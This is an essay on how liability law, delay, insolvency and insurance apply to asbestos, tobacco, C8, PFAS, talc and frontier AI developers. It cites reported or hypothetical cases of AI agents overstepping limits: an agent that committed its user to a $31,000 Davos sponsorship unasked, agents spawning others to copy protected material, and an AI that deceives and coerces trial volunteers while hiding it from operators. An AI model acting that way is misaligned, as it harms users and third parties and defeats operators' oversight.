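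The rule does give large companies a useful incentive to check how their contractors work, since they might have to pay for a contractor's share of a disaster. This could discourage them from handing dangerous work to small firms with few assets, as long as courts also treat the large company as a cause of the harm.

Dividing the loss is hard even when everyone can pay and nobody disputes the facts. In an example Ben-Shahar uses, two people separately set fires near a field. The first fire alone would have a 10 percent chance of destroying the field, and the second alone a 20 percent chance. Together they have a 50 percent chance, and the field burns. Splitting the loss in proportion to the risk each fire posed alone would charge the first person a third and the second two-thirds.

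Napel and Welter (2022), in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, suggest dividing compensation among companies that illegally fixed prices by using the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every possible order of joining. In the example of the two fires, the first fire adds 10 percentage points of risk if counted first and 30 if counted second, for an average of 20. The second adds 20 or 40, for an average of 30. The first person would therefore pay 40 percent of the loss and the second 60 percent.

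No division of the loss, including these two, gives both people the right incentive. The risk falls by 30 percentage points if only the first person sets no fire, and by 40 if only the second sets none. For both to have the right incentive, their expected payments would have to total 70 percent of the field's value, but the expected loss is only 50 percent. At least one of them therefore gains less from holding back than the field's owner gains from it.

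### An agent that bought a sponsorship

Harm from AI agents often has several contributors. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case, reported in the New York Times, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay that and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

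The commitment depended on a broad instruction, software that let an agent agree to payments, and the agent's choice of how to reach the goal. The agent can't pay damages. Under a California law approved in October 2025, the people and companies behind an AI system can't defend themselves simply by saying it acted autonomously. A court would still have to divide the loss among them.

Yao proposes that courts examine the particular step that did the harm, using the log of instructions, actions and approvals to answer four questions:

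- Did a person set a goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Did the step fall within the permissions the agent had?
- Was the step irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect other people, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set, but nothing suggests he had approved it. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor who chooses how to do a job. The developer or the company that deployed the agent may be liable if it set no spending limit and required no confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent unrestricted control over payments. If a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm without any prompting, however, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, because nothing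 connects the user's goal to that step.

The company most likely to owe damages often controls the log, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or selective. Ben-Shahar describes a similar but more general proposal by Porat and Stein to hold people liable for uncertainty that they created or could best have prevented. Either approach would give developers a reason to keep records that might count against them. Yao has not yet tested the framework against court decisions.

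Logs become harder to interpret when agents start other agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user asking an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starting several others to copy protected material for it. They propose a causal graph that connects the AI systems to the developers, deployers and users behind them. The graph could help a court see who contributed, but, like a perfect record of the two fires, it can't determine what share each should pay.

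### What would have happened anyway?

Even a complete log doesn't show what would have happened without the model. Ramakrishnan describes a model that may have enabled an attack on critical infrastructure, and a child with an existing mental illness who dies by suicide after using a chatbot. A transcript may show everything the chatbot wrote, but not whether the child would have lived without using it.

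Proportional liability would need a baseline figure like the town's 100 background cancers. To estimate this for suicides, researchers could compare a chatbot's users with similar non-users, but people who confide in a chatbot may already be more troubled.

Under a negligence rule, the victim also has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, and not only that its model did. Suppose a developer skips some safety tests and its model then gives someone dangerous advice. The victim has to show that the tests would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard. Weil argues that AI models are too opaque for victims to prove this reliably, and that developers should therefore be strictly liable.

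Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the rules when proof is this difficult. For example, if a company failed to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi, who helped found the economic analysis of accident law, went further in a 1998 case. He wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In an older case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had been missing for more than five hours. The court awarded full damages without proof that a search would have saved him.

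Judges tend to accept weaker proof of causation when they have strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan suggests that if strict liability made carelessness irrelevant, judges might dismiss more claims for lack of proof, though he calls this speculative. Alternatively, he suggests, they might keep considering how careless the developer had been without saying so.

Strict liability would help when the model's role is obvious, because nobody would need to work out what a skipped test might have found. It would do little for the victims of the suicide or the attack. The leniency that Ramakrishnan describes could leave a careless developer paying for deaths that would have happened anyway, much as the plant pays for 210 cancers after causing 110. What the developer owes would also depend partly on an evaluator's opinion of its conduct, which harm-based sanctions are meant to avoid.

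A false belief can cost someone money before anyone decides who was responsible, but a sanction requires that decision first. If Heyneman believed that his agent would keep to his instructions, he knew by the next morning, without a court ruling, that he was wrong. He might still have had to work out what went wrong to avoid repeating it. The developer, however, would face no sanction for selling an agent that could make such commitments unless a court assigned it part of the loss.

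## What happens when harm appears decades later?

Some hazards take so long to injure anyone that the people responsible have left before a victim can sue. The delay between exposure and harm, called latency, is usually several decades for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. By then the company may also have no records or no money. Even if it pays in full, it has had the use of that money in the meantime.

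### What is a distant penalty worth?

A company that earns 8 percent a year on its investments can set aside about $99 million today and have $1 billion in 30 years. If r is its annual return and q is the chance that it will ever pay, a penalty of P due in t years costs it the equivalent of

qP / (1 + r)ᵗ

today. With only a 40 percent chance of paying, the $1 billion penalty counts as about $40 million. The company would then refuse to spend $50 million now on a precaution that was certain to prevent the harm.

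Society may reasonably count injuries 30 years away for less than injuries today. Governments often discount future costs at around 3 percent a year, which makes $1 billion of harm in 30 years count as about $412 million. But even a company that was sure to pay would spend less than a quarter of what such a government would want. The gap is wider if the injuries come early and only the payment comes late.

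Managers may have shorter time horizons than their companies. A manager who will retire in ten years has little to lose from a judgment in thirty, unless the share price falls first. Over time, witnesses also die and files disappear, which usually hurts the victim more because the victim has to prove the case.

Legal time limits can end a claim before the victim knows about the injury. In 1963 the House of Lords rejected claims by British steelworkers with a lung disease caused by dust. Their time to sue had started when the dust damaged their lungs, and it had run out before they could have discovered the damage. Parliament changed the rule that year. In most American states, the time limit now starts when victims discover the injury or reasonably should have.

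Some states add an absolute limit that runs from the company's last act, like the 18-year cut-off for small aircraft. North Carolina's limit was ten years. Residents near a former electronics plant there learned in 2009 that their well water was contaminated, but the company had sold the site in 1987. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that federal law did not override the state's limit. These limits protect companies from defending decisions nobody remembers, but a ten-year limit reduces the expected penalty to zero for a disease that takes 30 years to appear.

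### Asbestos

Doctors had recognised asbestos as a cause of lung disease by 1900 and established its link to mesothelioma by 1960, according to GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011). American consumption kept rising until 1973, the year a federal appeals court first upheld a judgment against manufacturers of asbestos products. The victim, Clarence Borel, had installed insulation for more than thirty years and died before the trial. In the first successful lawsuits, lawyers produced evidence that manufacturers had known of the dangers and concealed them, or could have foreseen them.

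The number of claimants then grew to about 730,000 by the end of 2002, according to *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a study from the research organisation RAND. Companies and insurers had spent $70 billion by then. Claimants received 42 cents of each dollar, an average of about $40,000 each. Defence costs took 31 cents, and the claimants' lawyers and related expenses took 27.

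Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, which halted the lawsuits against it. The courts let the company emerge from bankruptcy by transferring its asbestos debts, and assets to pay them, to a trust for present and future victims. Congress wrote this arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994. By 2011, GAO reports, about 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos, and 60 trusts had been set up with about $37 billion. From 1988 to 2010 the trusts paid $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims, an average of about $5,300 per claim, though one person can claim from several trusts. Many trusts pay only part of what they agree a claim is worth. TCJL's *House Judiciary & Civil Jurisprudence Committee*, a submission from a Texas group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, puts the median share paid at about 25 percent.

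As the manufacturers ran out of money, lawyers sued companies with a weaker connection to asbestos, such as paper mills and food producers where the material was merely present. At least 8,400 organisations had become defendants by 2002. Carroll and colleagues warn that managers who think lawsuits have little to do with their behaviour have no reason to change it.

American mesothelioma cases peaked at roughly 2,500 a year in the early 2000s, about three decades after asbestos consumption peaked. Most of those patients had probably breathed in the fibres before the first large lawsuit payments, so precautions prompted by those payments would have come too late for them. The lawsuits may still have helped reduce later exposure. Consumption fell after 1973, but federal workplace limits had also just begun, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of the lawsuits.

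### Cigarettes

In 1950, researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers began suing in 1954, and over the next four decades they filed about 800 lawsuits and collected no damages. At first they struggled to prove that cigarettes had caused their cancer, or that manufacturers could have foreseen it. After packets began carrying a health warning in 1966, the companies argued that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it.

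The companies also refused to settle and made each case as expensive as possible. The family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who died in 1984, won $400,000 from a jury in 1988. An appeals court threw out the award, and the family gave up in 1992 after nine years of litigation.

Internal documents weakened the argument that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1994 a paralegal's copies of papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson reached researchers and journalists. In one, written in 1963, the company's top lawyer said it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Shortly before the papers reached them, the heads of the big tobacco companies had told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A smoker who knew about the cancer risk might still have been misled about how hard it would be to stop.

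State governments avoided the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke by suing for their own losses. Starting with Mississippi in 1994, they sought to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. In November 1998, the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states for at least $206 billion over 25 years, after settling separately with the other four states.

The two largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack the same day. Cigarette sales fell by more than 6 percent the next year, and the share of high-school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003. Higher state taxes and anti-smoking campaigns, one of them funded by the settlement, explain some of the decline.

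The people who had decided to deny the danger bore very little of the payment. Many executives from the 1950s and 1960s had retired or died, and shareholders from that period had kept their dividends. The annual payments also depended on how many cigarettes the companies sold after 1998, so the companies could pass most of the cost on to people who still smoked. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer analysed a similar proposal in 1998 and argued that it was really a tax on cigarettes. The payments worked fairly well as a price on a harmful activity, because higher prices discourage smoking, but much of the money for past wrongs came from customers who had been among the victims.

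### The C8 decision

The chemical company DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA is one of the PFAS, known as "forever chemicals" because they don't break down naturally. By the early 1980s DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic to animals and accumulated in human blood. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water near the plant and found PFOA in it.

Executives met that May to decide whether to stop, continue with an incinerator to reduce emissions, or continue without one. They understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping. They continued without an incinerator and more than doubled production. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017) examines whether this was the profitable choice.

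The published version, Shapira and Zingales (2026), estimates that building and running the incinerator would have cost $18.8 million in 1984 values. The harm to 70,000 nearby residents was at least $369 million, counting only six diseases and no environmental damage. DuPont eventually paid for a class action settlement, medical monitoring, a study of the residents' health and a government penalty, mostly agreed around 2005. In 2017 it paid $670 million to about 3,500 people with those diseases. These sanctions totaled more than $1.1 billion, but discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 percent, they were worth only about $100 million when the executives met.

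The incinerator was therefore worth its cost to DuPont only if the executives thought the chance of having to pay was above 19 percent. The largest payment, $670 million in 2017, lost the most value to delay. At that interest rate, it was worth about $31 million in 1984, less than half the combined value of the smaller payments from around 2005. If every payment had come ten years earlier, the total would have been worth $255 million, and a 7.4 percent chance would have justified the incinerator.

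Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19 percent, because the victims needed four strokes of luck:

- A family connection led them to a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to find C8 in the files.
- DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them.
- West Virginia had just begun to let people recover the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
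- The victims' lawyers used settlement money to pay tens of thousands of residents to give blood samples, which made it possible to link C8 to the diseases.

If each had a 50 percent chance, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time. This calculation understates the chance of detection because it covers only the route by which the truth came out. Another lawyer, regulator or scientist might have found a different one. But DuPont had been releasing C8 since 1951, and an incinerator could not have undone the earlier pollution. It might therefore have saved the company much less than $100 million, which would raise the break-even chance above 19 percent.

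The executives may also have thought the danger was small. A memo about the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term, low-level exposure was not a health hazard, though the memo left out important findings. DuPont did little to find out more. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study C8, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

By the time the national press took an interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no sign that press coverage had damaged the careers of the business executives involved. DuPont stopped using C8 by 2013 and switched to a related chemical whose long-term effects were still uncertain, so any victims of the replacement may have to wait just as long.

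Shapira and Zingales propose charging companies more interest on late payments. American courts often award no interest for the years before a judgment, and when they do award it, they usually award simple interest. If a company owes $100 million and pays 20 years late, it owes $260 million with simple interest at 8 percent. If it had invested the $100 million at the same rate, it would have $466 million, leaving $206 million after it paid. Compound interest at that rate would remove the gain. It would not cover the years before anyone fell ill, or help victims who never learn what caused their illness.

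### Forever chemicals and talc in 2026

On 3 November 2026, 3M, which had supplied DuPont with C8 until 2001, announced a settlement of injury claims over PFAS in firefighting foam (3M, 2026). Boone (2026) reports in *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'* that the company will pay up to $7.35 billion to as many as 120,000 people. That is about $61,000 each on average, before legal fees. 3M did not admit liability and can cancel the deal if too few people join.

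The payments run over nine years, with most of the money due from 2028 to 2033. Spreading them out lowers their real cost. EconoTimes' *3M Agrees to a $7.35 Billion PFAS Injury Settlement Over Nine Years* (2026) reports that 3M puts their present value at $5.8 billion, about a fifth less than the $7.35 billion total. 3M had already agreed to pay more than $10 billion to public water systems. In August a judge approved New Jersey's settlements with 3M and companies descended from DuPont, worth $3 billion in total according to Law360's *Judge Approves NJ's $3B PFAS Deals With 3M, DuPont*.

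Johnson & Johnson (J&J) has faced years of claims that asbestos in its talcum powder caused mesothelioma and that the powder caused ovarian cancer. The company says its talc is safe. It tried three times to resolve the claims through the bankruptcy of a subsidiary, and courts rejected the last attempt in 2025. In July 2026 it committed $5.5 billion to end the litigation (Claims Journal, *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims*, 2026). *J&J reaches sweeping talc deal that could end decade of litigation* (Knauth, 2026) reports that J&J expects to pay $3 billion of this in 2027 and that the total could rise if more people take part.

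Individual talc trials have ended very differently. In June 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that J&J had not been negligent in a case about three women who died of ovarian cancer (Law360, *J&J Cleared Of Talc Liability In LA Bellwether Trial*). A Minnesota judge upheld a $65.5 million award to a mother of three (Law360, *J&J Fails To Undo $65.5M Verdict In Minn. Talc Cancer Case*). A Massachusetts jury awarded $1.9 million after finding that J&J had caused a talc user's mesothelioma but not the user's death (Law360, *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*). The facts of these cases differed, but a manager choosing a talc supplier in the 1970s could hardly have predicted such awards.

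### Acting before the bill arrives

A penalty can change behaviour long before anyone pays it. Investors who expect a company to lose lawsuits will pay less for its shares today, and insurers can charge it more or refuse to cover it. A delay of decades between harm and judgment then weakens deterrence less than we would expect from discounting the future penalty.

There is good evidence that investors react early. In December 2018, Reuters reported that J&J had known for decades that its talc sometimes tested positive for small amounts of asbestos. The shares fell by about 10 percent that day, cutting the company's value by around $40 billion. That loss was about seven times what J&J committed in 2026, though investors may also have feared losing customers. J&J stopped selling talc-based baby powder in North America in 2020.

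3M also acted before it made its largest payments. In 2000, under pressure from regulators, it announced that it would stop making C8 and related chemicals. In late 2022 it said it would stop making PFAS entirely by the end of 2025, citing regulation and the changing expectations of investors and others. A group of investors managing $8 trillion had recently urged chemical companies to phase out such substances. When 3M stopped selling C8 to DuPont after the first announcement, DuPont began making its own.

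In 1918, a statistician at the insurer Prudential reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally turned down asbestos workers because of the presumed risk to their health. This protected the insurers but cost the manufacturers nothing. Liability insurers had more influence over manufacturers, but they began excluding asbestos and most pollution from standard policies only in the 1980s, after the lawsuits had become expensive.

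Investors and liability insurers can only react to what they know. J&J's shares fell when a journalist published the test results, decades after the first tests. In 1984 DuPont's executives knew that C8 was in the tap water, but its shareholders didn't. Staff were already calling C8 the company's "number one legal issue" in the 1980s. The executives evidently knew that DuPont might be held liable, but that wasn't enough to make them pay for an incinerator.

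DuPont was much more careful with its own workers. In 1981, after a rat study suggested that C8 could cause birth defects, it moved women out of the unit that handled the chemical. It also set strict limits on employees' exposure. It may have felt more responsible for them, but a worker's illness would also have been much easier to trace to the plant than a neighbour's.

### Dangers that nobody has proved

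The tobacco companies and many asbestos manufacturers hid what they knew, so they would have been liable under either negligence or strict liability. The choice between the two rules matters more when a company honestly doesn't know whether its product is dangerous.

In 1982 New Jersey's highest court held asbestos companies liable for failing to warn of dangers even if nobody could have discovered them at the time. It reasoned that this would encourage companies to invest in safety research. Two years later it largely confined the ruling to asbestos, and most American courts now hold a company liable for failing to warn only if it could have known of the danger. The court's reasoning is sound in principle, but a long delay before harm appears weakens the incentive. If the harm will appear in 30 years, a company using an 8 percent discount rate values avoiding $100 of liability at less than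 $10 today.

Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, argues that negligence is the better rule when a product may harm many people at once. Suppose 1,000 people use a product and each has a 10 percent chance of losing $10,000. If the losses are independent, as when a factory occasionally makes a faulty item, a strictly liable company will usually owe close to $1 million. If the losses all depend on whether the design is toxic, the company has a 90 percent chance of owing nothing and a 10 percent chance of owing $10 million, so its bill is far less predictable even though the average is the same.

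Each user faces the same risk in both cases. In Franzoni's model, the cost of bearing uncertainty grows with the variance of the loss, a measure of how widely it can differ from the average. If the company dislikes uncertainty as much as each user does, bearing the toxic-design risk costs it 1,000 times as much as it would cost all the users together. When the losses are independent, the two costs are equal. Franzoni adds that scientific doubt about the probability of harm also raises the cost of uncertainty, and that the result still holds when companies can buy insurance, if the insurer also dislikes uncertainty.

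American and European law roughly follow this pattern. Courts apply strict liability to individual items that leave the factory faulty, but judge designs and warnings by a standard close to negligence.

The argument is weaker for a company like 3M, whose shareholders can spread their money over many companies and so may barely notice a loss that would ruin a family. The model also relies on an approximation for small losses, and cancer is a large loss. The argument applies better to a small manufacturer, or to an insurer that could face thousands of claims at once.

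Franzoni also asks who should bear uncertainty, not which rule prevents more harm. Franzoni assumes that both rules can make companies take the right care, and leaves out risks that nobody could have known about. When harm appears decades later, a court deciding negligence must establish what the company knew, or should have known, at the time, and the evidence may be gone. In the C8 litigation, DuPont's leading toxicologist on the chemical had destroyed his records, and so had the head of a team that had raised the acceptable level of C8 from 1 part per billion to 150. The judge had the team leader's deleted files recovered, and they showed that she had originally favoured the lower limit. The judge also ruled that jurors would be told to draw conclusions against DuPont from the toxicologist's missing records.

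## Can liability deter a catastrophe too large to pay for?

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Even a rich company is judgment-proof if that harm is large enough. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a party treats any liability greater than its assets as equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 to lose responds to a possible judgment of $100,000 as they would to one of $30,000.

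In Shavell's model of precaution, a strictly liable injurer with assets y therefore minimises

x + p(x) · min(y, h)

instead of x + p(x)h. If y is less than h, the injurer spends too little on care. It also engages in the activity too often, because other people bear part of the cost.

Negligence usually deters better than strict liability when the injurer can't pay for the full harm, as it does when damages are too low. Under strict liability, the haulage firm skips its $300 brake check if it has less than $60,000 to lose, whereas under negligence it skips the check only if it has less than $15,000 to lose.

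*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that the comparison can reverse when care costs money rather than effort. If an accident would take everything a firm has, the firm would then have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so the precautions are partly free. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it should matter little for rare catastrophes.

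### A developer with $5 billion

Ramakrishnan describes an AI developer, worth less than $1 trillion, that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might owe nothing, because a jury could find that it took reasonable care.

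Another of his examples shows how much this depends on the court. In it, a catastrophe would cause $200 billion in harm, and the developer has $5 billion and can choose one of three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
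| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, though society would be much better off with the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the stronger regimes. That is true if the court accepts the advanced regime as reasonable care, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if the court requires the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the developer does better to buy the basic regime and risk bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million.

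Under negligence, the developer would comply with the strictest standard only if it had at least $30 billion to lose. Under strict liability, it would choose the comprehensive regime if it had at least $37.5 billion to lose, so negligence has only a modest advantage. A court might even get more safety from this developer by setting a lower standard.

Real juries are less predictable, and Ramakrishnan points out that with stakes this high, even a slightly better chance of escaping liability is worth a lot. If a developer with $800 billion faces a 1 percent risk of disaster, raising its chance of a favourable verdict by ten percentage points is worth $800 million. He adds that company lawyers can use this argument to press for better testing, which they can't do under strict liability. But hindsight made mock jurors much more willing to blame a city for a flood. After a trillion-dollar disaster,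 few jurors may believe that the developer was careful, and a developer that expects this has less reason to be careful.

### Oil wells and subsidiaries

Companies with little to lose seem to behave worse. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas companies to buy private insurance against damage that their own assets couldn't cover. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the requirement's effects by comparing companies that it affected differently. Among small companies, environmental outcomes improved substantially and production fell. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the production that small companies gave up. Some high-cost production stopped, and its harm may have exceeded its value.

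According to the American Economic Association, which published the study, insurers set premiums based on each driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. A small company with a bad record therefore had to pay for its risk before anything went wrong. Part of the environmental benefit came from a change in which companies drilled, so the study doesn't show that the same managers became more careful.

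A company can also sell a well before the clean-up bill arrives. Sealing, or plugging, an old well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, and about 2.1 million abandoned American wells remain unplugged. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) traced hundreds of thousands of sales and other transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-earning wells were especially likely to pass to low-earning companies. After the transfer, these wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. Small companies may run ageing wells more cheaply, which would be a good reason to sell, but lower running costs alone wouldn't explain why fewer wells get plugged.

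Large companies can also keep a dangerous business in a subsidiary. In 1998 the US Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* decision made it harder to charge some parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared these companies' subsidiaries with others before and after the decision. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parents gained protection. Production didn't explain the increase, but these plants had invested less in reducing pollution.

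Akey and Appel (2019) report that the effect was concentrated among parent companies close to financial distress, which probably cared more about finding cash than about a distant clean-up bill. The effect was fairly small, perhaps because regulators still limited emissions and the subsidiaries were still liable. Because the finding concerns routine pollution, it is weak evidence of how a company would treat a risk that could destroy it.

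### Insurance or assets

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 judgment, seven-tenths of the premium goes toward covering damages they could never have paid themselves. Governments therefore sometimes make insurance compulsory, or bar parties with too few assets from engaging in a dangerous activity.

An asset requirement is simple but crude. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has an expected harm of only $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. An owner who could easily pay $100,000 might still fail a $2 million asset test.

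Under compulsory insurance, people instead pay for expected harm through their premiums. Without insurance, someone with $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, and they will give up the activity if it isn't worth that much to them.

The effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly. If it can, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. Shavell proves that in that case the best insurance requirement does more good than the best asset requirement.

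If the insurer can't observe care, insurance makes people less careful. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $100,000 judgment has only $20,000 at stake after buying $80,000 of cover. Even a policy too small to prevent bankruptcy reduces care somewhat, because the premium leaves the person with less to lose. If the same person faces a $1 million judgment and pays $30,000 for cover, they have only $170,000 left to lose.

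Compulsory insurance can still be worthwhile in that case, because it discourages activities that aren't worth their risk. Suppose an activity has a 10 percent chance of doing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are. It is worth $5,000 to most people and $15,000 to the rest. A $10,000 premium stops the first group and allows the second to continue. An asset test would have to require $50,000 to stop the first group, and it would also exclude anyone in the second group with less than that.

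### When do insurers prevent accidents?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs the harm insurers prevent against the carelessness insurance encourages. Insurers can charge safer customers less, inspect customers, make them pay part of each loss, and refuse to cover those who ignore advice. Some fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to fill in checklists and hide information.

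Insurers reduce risk when they can observe precautions, reward them, and expect to pay for losses out of their own funds. They merely spread risk when they charge careful and careless customers the same price, or when checking precautions costs more than it saves. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because customers avoid products that hurt them but have less reason to avoid a company that endangers strangers.

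For frontier AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers, that covers only catastrophic risks. Competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research that also helps their rivals. He would also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, since the risk would stay within the company. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not finance the research.

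Insurance could also counter leading developers' tendency to underestimate risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they move fastest. With insurance, they have to pay a premium now, based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own.

But insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, Weil said in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. At $10 million per life, a figure American agencies use, that would pay for 1,000 deaths. A $10 billion policy also wouldn't change the choice between Ramakrishnan's two releases. Each has a 1 percent chance of exhausting the policy, so a fair premium for either is $100 million. The insurer therefore has a reason to make a disaster less likely, but no reason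 to reduce the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, because investors feared that one accident could ruin them and insurers would not cover the whole risk. The United States responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for a nuclear accident to what *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes as the maximum insurance available to the industry. Each site now has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion.

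European countries that follow the Paris Convention also combine several sources of money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the participating states together. These sums would cover little of the damage from a severe accident. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation for the Fukushima disaster at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. Japanese law set no limit on the operator's liability, but the company couldn't pay and needed government support to stay in business.

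Trout would make frontier developers strictly liable, up to a fixed limit, for AI catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. Victims could sue only the developer, so insurers would not have to cover several companies for the same disaster. He argues that a limit well above the developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would improve on the present situation, in which bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. He thinks a limit above about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. But reducing a dangerous activity is one of the purposes of strict liability, so that reduction is not obviously a reason for a lower limit.

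The best argument for the nuclear model is how closely its insurers watch the plants. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers harm to the public, sends specialist engineers to inspect reactors and shares their recommendations with operators. A second insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the two top executives lost their jobs.

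Nuclear operators also faced a powerful regulator and a public ready to turn against the whole industry after one accident, so insurance wasn't their only reason to operate safely. A proposal in Lawfare for "shared residual liability" would make frontier AI companies share responsibility in a similar way. They would then have a reason to monitor each other, though each might leave the monitoring to its rivals.

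Weil rejects the Price–Anderson model of nuclear liability for AI. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so a regulator can require the necessary measures while the public bears the remaining risk of a very large accident. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers to bear that risk themselves or through private insurers. He thinks the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

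### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Some catastrophes would leave no court to hear a lawsuit, or nobody to bring one. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of earning its developer $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected profit is $50 billion, while the expected loss is 8,000 lives, or $80 billion at $10 million per life. Releasing the model is a bad bet for the world, but the developer still expects to gain because its owners' lives are only a small part of that loss and nobody could sue for the rest.

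Weil proposes punitive damages for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

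He gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A victim's punitive damages, S, are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause, so the first fraction is the victim's share. EP measures how closely the catastrophic risk moves with this victim's kind of injury. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by a tenth. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

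Suppose deception caused half of the trial's injuries and a mistake in calculating doses caused the rest. If EP is 1 for deception and 0.2 for the mistake, the average is 0.6. Each participant injured by the deception receives about $33 million in punitive damages, and each one injured by the mistake receives about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but more of it is for the deception, which could have led to something much worse.

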